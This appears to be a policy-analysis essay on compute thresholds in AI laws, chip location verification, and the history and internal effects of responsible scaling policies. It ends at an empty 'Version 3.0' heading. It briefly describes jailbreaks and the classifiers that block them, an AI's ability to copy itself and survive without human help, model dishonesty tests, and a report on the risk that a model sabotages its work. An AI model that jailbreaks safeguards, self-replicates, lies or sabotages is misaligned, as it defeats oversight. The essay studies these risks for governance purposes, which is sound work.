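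6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and 38% of the American threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would cross the EU threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion.

An outsider can make a similar estimate from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips running for a year, or 25,000 if they averaged 40% of full speed. A cloud company would notice a customer renting that many and could report it without seeing the customer's data or model design.

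### What the thresholds trigger

| Legal text | Threshold | Main consequences | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notify the government, report security measures, share safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | In force |
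| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and a cost of at least $100 million | Safety testing and other duties | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Safety disclosures and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety disclosures and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, writes that developers above the relevant compute threshold would "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies this applied to.

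The American and European thresholds had different purposes. The executive order's threshold covered models trained with more compute than any existing model, so that the government would learn of them early. By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold covered models already on the market. The EU Act also lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk even if it exceeds the threshold.

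Both state laws set a revenue threshold as well as a compute threshold. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company could train a model above 10^26 operations and avoid most of them.

### Where the numbers came from

The idea that governments could steer AI through hardware appeared in print five years before any of these laws. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Hwang argued that the supply of chips would shape how AI developed and who could use it. Hwang did not propose a training threshold, so the paper could have influenced these laws only through its general ideas.

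Two later contributions made a threshold more practical. In 2022, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the compute used to train notable models, a figure developers often keep secret. OpenAI never disclosed the compute used for GPT-4, for example, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a way to enforce limits on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the developer's account of the run.

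In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed how a law might define the models it covers, and gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple threshold. The executive order President Biden signed on 30 October used the same number.

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Girish Sastry and colleagues, is the best-known paper on the subject. It came out in February 2024, after the executive order and after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, so it can't have caused either, though its authors may have advised officials earlier. Heim and Koessler's paper came out later still. They describe the academic literature on thresholds as scarce and say more is urgently needed because regulators were already using thresholds.

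The match between the July paper and the order is weaker evidence than it looks. A drafter who wanted a round number just above every existing model, with GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, would have chosen 10^26 without any help. Suppose the match is 60% likely if published research determined the number and 25% likely if it did not. Starting from 30%, the chance that research determined it rises to:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 51%

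A stranger number, such as 3 × 10^25, would have been much more telling.

The AI companies are a possible shared source for the idea of a compute threshold. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that compute would be the easiest way to define which models need a licence, though perhaps not the best. *Frontier AI Regulation* had co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Officials consulting these companies could have picked up the idea without reading the paper.

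Those who wrote the order don't appear to have explained publicly why they chose 10^26. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called it an arbitrary threshold for the short term. The European Commission did say that its own threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. That suggests the drafters started from the models they wanted to cover and chose a number to fit. If so, estimates like Epoch AI's were more useful to them than any theoretical argument about the danger of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

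The fullest explanation by a legislator comes from Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, who defended the bill's threshold in a letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, Wiener called 10^26 "a clear way to exclude from safety testing requirements many models" known to lack the ability to cause critical harm. Developers had already tested the existing models for hazardous capabilities. On this account, the threshold reflects which models had been tested rather than an estimate of where danger begins.

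Research is more likely to have affected the choice of compute as the measure. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act that placed duties on every foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks) and had no compute threshold, but by December the negotiators had added one. The July paper and the American order both came out between those dates. European negotiators were much more likely to notice the order, so the paper's ideas may have reached them mostly through it.

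Something similar happened in the American states. Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, used the order's number, 10^26. He kept it in SB 53, which he wrote after the veto, and New York uses it too. President Trump revoked the order after less than 15 months, but by then 10^26 was the standard American figure, and a drafter could copy it from the order or from California without knowing of any research. Later papers may still have helped defend the number against critics.

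Using 10^25 in Biden's order would have made a modest difference. The government would have received reports on a handful of existing models, some of which their developers had already tested and described in public. A law with no threshold would have differed more, either by covering hundreds of harmless models or by leaving companies to argue about whether theirs counted as "advanced".

### A poor and ageing proxy

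The most prominent critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research division of the AI company Cohere. In a July 2024 paper quoted by ABC News, she found "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk and predicted that thresholds as currently designed would probably fail to reduce that risk. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related worry when he vetoed SB 1047 two months later, saying that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

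Heim and Koessler concede much of this. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, but none of these three relationships is tight. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, and neither depends on how the developer trained the model.

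They argue that compute is still good enough as an "initial filter". A law can use it to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, then use the test results to decide which protections to require. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a platform's size doesn't prove that it does harm. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article sceptical of the metric, accepts that a law covering only certain models needs clear criteria, because a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty.

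This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some tests and paperwork, and in Europe can apply to be excused. It's a weaker answer to Newsom's worry, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage.

As algorithms improve, dangerous models become more likely to fall below a compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would need a sixteenth as much three years later, or about 6 × 10^24, which is below both the European and American thresholds.

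Heim and Koessler estimate that the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, enough to cover the tenfold gap between the two thresholds in 20 months. As of July 2024, they found one model on sale in the EU whose developer had officially reported crossing 10^25, and several more that had probably crossed it. About a year later, Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25.

These two trends are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. Lawmakers who want to watch the newest and least understood models should raise it as the largest models grow. Those who want to catch every model as capable as the ones that worried people in 2023 should lower it, and would eventually have to regulate university laboratories. Heim and Koessler give reasons for both changes and don't say which should take priority. A fixed threshold of 10^26 suits the first purpose for a few years and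 the second hardly at all. But the Commission can amend the EU figure without a new law, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

Much of a model's ability now comes from improvements made after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, could perform like one trained with 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin, but recommend counting only the main run, because later training usually added around 1% to total training compute, and at most 14%, among the large models they knew of.

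That recommendation has aged badly. In July 2025 xAI indicated that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, had used about as much compute as the main training run for Grok 4. The EU's AI Act counts the cumulative compute used to train a model, and its preamble includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in that total. California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it is a better law for departing from Heim and Koessler's advice on this point.

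No training threshold counts the compute a model uses to answer a question. This amount was tiny per request when the thresholds were new, but developers have since built models that reason at length before they answer, and do better the longer they reason. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argued that rules based on training compute could become less effective if developers get more of their progress this way. Two companies might train identical models, one of which becomes far more capable because its owner can afford to run it for longer. Legislators could add a test based on a developer's revenue or total computing capacity. The revenue tests in California and New York already partly serve this purpose, although they are mainly meant to spare small firms.

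### Checking where chips are

Thresholds apply to companies that a government can identify, but the American government may not know that a Chinese buyer holds smuggled chips. Researchers proposed that the chips themselves should help prove where they are.

The method uses signal travel time to work out how far away a chip could be. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the chip's owner says it is in Singapore but it is really in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, a server in Singapore can't get a reply in less than 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but not closer.

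The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer in Singapore could answer for it. A smuggler who extracted the key could defeat the check. The method is too imprecise to show which side of a border a chip is on when it is nearby. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, and an ordinary network delay of a few milliseconds would hide that distance.

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne set out a version of this scheme in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. A few months earlier, CNAS had published *Secure, Governable Chips*, on building controls into AI hardware. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act. According to AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), the bill would require the Commerce Department to make location verification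 a condition of exporting covered chips, and would require exporters to report tampering or diversion.

The wording of a later draft is some evidence that it drew on the think-tank reports. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server". The reports had applied the idea of landmarks to AI chips about a year earlier, when few others were doing so. The drafters might instead have got the term from an engineer, since landmarks are a standard idea in research on locating computers on the internet. Still, research probably had more effect on this clause than on the choice of 10^26.

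There are rival explanations here too. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who backs the bill, is a physicist who designed computer chips before he entered politics, and he could have worked out the principle on his own. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks, so the idea had support in both parties, and in both Congress and the administration, within weeks of the bill's introduction.

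The clause weakened somewhat as the bill advanced. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 as offering about four options, including location checks by ping and periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would need to choose only one, and would have a year to impose the requirement, longer than under the 2025 bill. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors came. If Commerce chose only audits, the statute would include the researchers' proposal without applying it to any chip.

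Industry opposition may explain some of the changes. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is useful but not conclusive, because he wants the bill to pass.

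Location checks could do harm even if they work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the added functions could give attackers a new way into American chips and the systems that depend on them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that location checks can protect privacy and would let companies export more chips, because without them the government must choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling. The security risk depends heavily on the design. A chip that only answers a timed message gives an attacker less to exploit than one that a distant server can switch off.

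Events outside research did much to advance the bill. The House committee approved it a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it along with two other chip bills. A scandal then broke over Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) credits it with reviving the effort to restrict chip sales. The Super Micro case and the Huang scandal together opened what Kingdon calls a policy window for a proposal that researchers had already prepared.

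The Chip Security Act was still not law on 5 December 2026. Two days earlier, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The head of one advocacy group told Marketplace that at least a couple of the chip measures had as much as a 65% chance of passing.

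## How responsible scaling policies spread from a proposal to companies and laws

A compute threshold determines which developers a law covers. The newest laws in American states, and the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, call for covered developers to write a safety framework. Companies began publishing such frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, as responsible scaling policies (RSPs).

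### The proposal

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, did the most to promote the idea. Until December 2023 it was ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center. In its post *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023, METR asked each developer to state which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep building or releasing stronger models.

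METR's first example is a model that makes biological weapons easier to build. Applied to that example, the five parts of a policy look roughly like this:

- Limits are the capabilities that current protections can't handle. Here, the limit is the ability to guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory work that now takes an expert.
- Protections are the safeguards a developer needs before it can safely hold or release such a model. Nobody, including the company's own staff, should be able to get help with weapons from it, and thieves should be unable to steal its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).
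- Evaluation is testing that catches the capability early. The developer might test for weapons knowledge at fixed points during training, and act on warning signs before the model reaches the limit.
- Response is what the developer does if a model crosses the limit before the protections are ready.
- Accountability is whatever lets other people check that all this happens. Outsiders might review the test results, and the board might have to approve any change to the limit.

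The right response depends on which protection is missing. A developer that can't stop users from getting weapons advice from a model should not deploy it, even internally. A developer that can't secure the model's weights should also stop developing models with such capabilities until its security improves, because merely having the model is dangerous. METR thought a policy might require an indefinite pause for more extreme capabilities, such as the power to cause human extinction.

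METR hoped responsible scaling policies would appeal both to people who expect catastrophe, because developers promise to stop if a test finds dangerous capabilities, and to people who think the worry is premature, because nothing is restricted until then. However, the policies depend on the tests, and METR admitted that the science of testing was very new and that tests might miss dangers or constantly raise false alarms.

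The proposal also had an escape clause. A developer might continue past its own limit if less careful rivals were racing ahead and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

### Who thought of it

METR credits Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, with much of the content and design, and thanks Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy's AI work, collaborated with METR in 2023 to "develop and pitch" the idea. Painter (2025) gives METR slightly more of the credit in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, writing that METR formulated the request to companies in early 2023 with input from Christiano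 and other advisers.

Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. It had worked with METR on the text, so the order of publication is weak evidence of who had the idea. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, as METR was then called, with leadership in "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its approach. This is fairly credible, since a company has some reason to present a good idea as its own, though crediting an independent evaluator also makes the policy look less self-serving.

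In the policy document, Anthropic (2023) describes the commitments as in the spirit of the framework by Christiano and ARC Evals, and also of emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US.

Anthropic's main contribution was a system of AI safety levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Level 1 covers harmless systems such as a chess program. Level 2 covers models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, including Anthropic's own at the time. Level 3 covers models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Each level requires stricter security and release conditions than the one below it.

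The analogy is imperfect because biologists already have the organisms that need the highest-security laboratories, whereas nobody had built a level 4 AI. Anthropic therefore defined only the first three levels and promised to define the fourth before training a level 3 model. The company did substantial work on the policy itself, rather than just signing a document that METR had written. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, says that he devised the levels, wrote several drafts from scratch, and spent 10% to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, and that a co-founder spent half of theirs.

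The idea of testing for dangerous capabilities was older than either text. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should use such tests to decide whether to train and release models. Christiano and Jack Clark of Anthropic were co-authors. The RSP added a public promise, made in advance, about what each test result would lead to.

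### The risk-management criticism

In October 2023 a critic who had helped draft AI standards for European and international bodies argued that RSPs were a poor substitute for ordinary risk management. Under a general standard such as ISO 31000, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. It then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each outcome is, and adds safeguards until the risk is acceptable. American nuclear regulators, for instance, require reactor designs expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

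An RSP limits capabilities, which are only one cause of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack using its model. The yearly chance that somebody steals the weights is 5%, the chance that the thief then attempts an attack is 1%, and the chance that the attack succeeds is 10%:

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 20,000

This is acceptable. If the chance of theft is really 20%, the risk is 1 in 5,000, twice what the company tolerates. The model would get the same score on a biology test in both cases.

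The critic also objected that the framework didn't require developers to look for risks they hadn't thought of, such as several moderate capabilities that are dangerous in combination. Another objection was that the escape clause let a company abandon its commitments by arguing that it was more responsible than its rivals. The critic thought "voluntary safety commitments" would have been a more honest name, because "responsible scaling" suggests that continued scaling is responsible.

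METR edited its post on 26 October in response to criticism. The revised version says that voluntary commitments will not be enough to contain the risks and that RSPs are no substitute for regulation "now or in the future". A week later, Amodei told the UK's AI Safety Summit that RSPs were a prototype for regulation. These replies address the fear that governments would leave the matter to companies, but they don't supply the missing risk estimates.

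A better defence is that nobody could have estimated the risk reliably. If the true chance of an attack could be anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, a company can pick whichever figure lets it proceed. The critic's answer was that nuclear engineers in the 1970s had very few accidents to count, but produced estimates anyway and got better with practice. On balance, the critic seems right that a developer should say how much risk it accepts, because it accepts some whenever it releases a model. In 2023, though, an outsider could probably check a specific capability more easily than a probability.

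Parts of the criticism entered official guidance almost at once. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published the day after METR's edit, suggests that companies reassess the risk that remains after they add safeguards and consider setting explicit criteria for acceptable risk. Companies have moved more slowly, and their frameworks still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

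### From one company to twelve

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October. Most of the companies described existing practices and had no policy that tied capabilities to safeguards. OpenAI published such a policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

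The largest increase came from a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Speaking early that year, Painter said some companies were still publishing their policies that week.

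The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered three policies in August 2024. The December 2025 edition covers twelve, adding those of Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page lists six signatories that had published nothing, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. So 12 of the 20 signatories had done roughly what they promised.

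Only eight of the twelve policies include the most demanding part of the original idea, conditions for halting development, and some of those conditions are loose. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI says it will halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards, but its leadership makes the final decisions and may accept remaining risks.

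xAI sets a numerical condition for release, which is unusual and easy to check. On a test of honesty called MASK, its model must be dishonest less than half the time. This is a precise threshold, but a model that lies 49% of the time would pass, so precision alone does not make a policy strict.

### What reached the law

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table compares the code and SB 53 with METR's proposal, and uses METR's own count of company policies.

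| Part of the 2023 proposal | Company policies that include it, out of 12 | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | 9 | Define measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which the model has not reached | Describe thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Protections | 12 for deployment, 11 for securing weights | Apply safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them | Describe the safeguards |
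| Evaluation | 9 say when or how often | Evaluate the model | Describe how the company assesses models |
| Response | 9 on halting deployment, 8 on halting development | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Review risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy |
| Accountability | 12 | Report to the European AI Office | Publish the framework, comply with it, and describe the use of outside assessors |

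The EU code comes closest to a mandatory pause. A company that signs it must stop developing, selling or using a model if it judges the model's systemic risks unacceptable. The company defines the risk tiers and makes the judgement, so a halt is partly its own choice. The rule is also based on risk rather than capability, as the 2023 critic had wanted.

SB 53 has no such rule. A developer must describe how it reviews risks before deployment, but it could legally describe a process that never leads to a halt. Large developers must also comply with the framework they publish under the law. A voluntary promise to pause would become enforceable if a company included it there, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment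 from its RSP in February 2026.

New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. METR had named third-party audits as a long-term goal, but its 2023 proposal asked companies only to provide opportunities for outside criticism.

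Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, say that the company frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian, New York and EU rules. This is plausible because legislators find it easier to require what companies already do, which Karnofsky had in mind from the start. By the time California enacted SB 53, a dozen companies had shown that they could publish a framework without ruining their business. For the same reason, the laws copied the less demanding parts of the idea. The original proposal centred on requiring particular safeguards at particular capability levels, which no American state does.

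Laws now also influence companies and researchers. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached. METR's model framework for companies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws primarily on the EU code. METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so it may have influenced how officials understand the code.

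### Would companies have written them anyway?

Anthropic announced much of the plan in *Core views on AI safety*, dated 8 March 2023, six months before it adopted the policy. The company said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. These plans cover most of METR's five parts.

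Anthropic would therefore probably have published something similar without METR, but the March statement may not have been independent. Painter dates METR's formulation of the idea to early 2023, when ARC Evals was already testing Anthropic's models. Karnofsky is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Because of these close connections, outsiders can't tell whether the company or its advisers thought of the commitment first.

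Government pressure is the main rival explanation, and Anthropic sometimes encouraged that explanation. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, part of a reply to the British request, Anthropic welcomes the government's advocacy of such policies, says it agrees they are key, and continues, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". "This" could refer to the government's advocacy or to Anthropic's own opinion, and a company writing to a government has an incentive to leave that unclear.

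The British pressure came partly from the proposal. METR's post links to discussions of responsible scaling by Donelan and a California state senator, so politicians were using the phrase before METR published anything about it. On the day Anthropic released its policy, Donelan told Parliament that Christiano had joined the advisory board of the government's AI taskforce, as UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) records. In November, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), she told the Commons that she had been advocating "responsible capability scaling", which she compared to a smoke alarm.

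The British paper of October 2023 gives "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an example of something to test for. This was ARC Evals' own term for an AI's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems. A civil servant would be unlikely to invent the same four words, so the paper's drafters had evidently encountered ARC Evals' work, though they could have produced the same list of recommendations without it. Magic's policy also uses the term.

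A comparison with the earlier White House commitments shows more clearly what the proposal added. In July 2023, after months of public alarm about AI, the leading companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden. The British paper recommends nine processes and lists six that many companies had already promised that July, including testing, security and research on risks, but not responsible capability scaling. Strong government pressure had therefore produced promises to test models, but no general promise about what companies would do if a test went badly. Three months later, with the RSP in circulation, the British government put responsible capability scaling first on its list.

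The comparison is imperfect because the White House had to get companies to agree to its text, whereas the British paper was explicitly optional, and a government risks little by recommending a pause that nobody has to carry out. But the companies at Seoul did promise such a pause, which suggests that Anthropic's and OpenAI's examples had made the promise easier to accept.

The other companies probably needed both the template and the pressure. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta answered the British request in 2023 without adopting policies based on thresholds, and adopted them only after signing a pledge with a deadline. METR had no power to set deadlines, but it could tell companies what to write, and Painter says it directly advised many of them. The policies have different names and come from different kinds of businesses, but they share a structure in which capability thresholds trigger stronger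 safeguards.

The post of 26 September made very little difference, because Anthropic had already published its policy and Donelan was already promoting the idea. The work that METR and its advisers did on RSPs, taken together, mattered more. Without it, there is perhaps an 80% chance that Anthropic would still have published a policy linking capabilities to safeguards by the end of 2024, and perhaps a 40% chance that at least ten companies would have had comparable policies by the end of 2025. Governments would probably still have held summits and asked for commitments, but they might well have received another set of promises to test models and share information, like those of July 2023.

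## What responsible scaling policies changed inside AI companies

Twelve companies had published safety policies by the end of 2025, but a policy makes a difference only if staff build a safeguard, delay a model or refuse a customer when they otherwise would not have. Outsiders can rarely see such choices. Most of the available evidence is about Anthropic, and much of it comes from one employee.

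### Karnofsky's account

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic introduced a very different version of its responsible scaling policy (RSP), Holden Karnofsky published a long account of what the earlier versions had achieved. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of RSPs in 2023. He started advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, joined full-time in January 2025, and led the work on the new version.

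The successes he reports reflect well on an idea he helped design, and the failures justify the rewrite he led. Both kinds of claim serve his interests, so they need checking against other evidence.

Karnofsky's most favourable claim is that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something very like the RSP. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Researchers prioritised these classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on the company to withstand jailbreaks.

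Once the classifiers existed, engineers had to build them into every product without making it slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and check that companies offering the models on their own platforms ran the same classifiers. These people worked in different departments, had other priorities and did not all agree about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a stated company goal and an official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who kept asking about it.

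In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for real-time classifiers, vetted exemptions and monitoring after the fact, as the protections it would need for models at AI safety level 3. It activated that level seven months later, in May 2025, so it did not invent the connection between the plan and the protections afterwards.

Other companies' behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic says that some have since added similar classifiers for biological weapons, which could mean that its example spread or that any company with a capable enough model would have built them. In July 2025 OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it was treating the product as highly capable in biology under its own Preparedness Framework and had activated the matching safeguards. It did so without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice do severe harm. All the leading American developers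 have a policy of this kind, so none of them can show what a company with equally good models would have done without one.

Karnofsky is probably right that the policy improved these defences. He is unsure whether they were worth the effort, and Anthropic still can't say how dangerous its models would be without them. The models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that doesn't prove they could help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

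### Security and the pressure on judgement

Karnofsky calls the policy's effects on security mixed. It led Anthropic to build up its security staff faster, which he thinks was good. It also led the company to concentrate on stopping thieves from copying model weights. One of the main measures was a limit on how fast data can leave the company's network. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. With outgoing traffic capped at 10 megabits per second, the theft would take more than nine days, and the company might detect it in that time. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that the attention to weights led Anthropic to neglect duller improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack.

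Anthropic met its security standard partly by improving its security and partly by relaxing the standard. In the same month that it activated level 3, it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders, and protecting against them was unrealistic in the time available. He thinks the company would probably meet the easier standard even without the cap on outgoing data.

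The most worrying claim in the account is that the old policy put pressure on risk assessment. People understood it to require protection against state-backed hackers once a model crossed the next thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought could well happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. Declaring a threshold crossed could have badly damaged the company, and he felt enormous pressure to find that models were below the thresholds, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

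A simple calculation shows how this pressure could affect even honest assessors. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If missing a real crossing does 3 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the company should declare a crossing when 3p is more than 1 − p, or when p is above 25%. Now suppose the policy requires a long pause after every declaration, so that a false alarm does 9 units of harm. The company should then declare a crossing only when 3p is more than 9(1 − p), or when p is above 75%. If the same test results put p at 50%, the company should declare a crossing in the first case but not in the second.

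Anthropic's public statements are consistent with this. Two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Pressure on the company could explain this statement, but so could poor tests. Despite the favourable finding, Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. The report included much of what Anthropic would have had to put in a safety case if the model had crossed the threshold.

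The policy also had a smaller, plausible effect inside Anthropic. After the company published a report on its level 3 safeguards, staff who wanted to loosen one were told that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. In 2024 a review of the policy's first year found that one set of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. These lapses were minor, and the fact that the company tracked them suggests that it took the policy seriously.

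### Version 3.0

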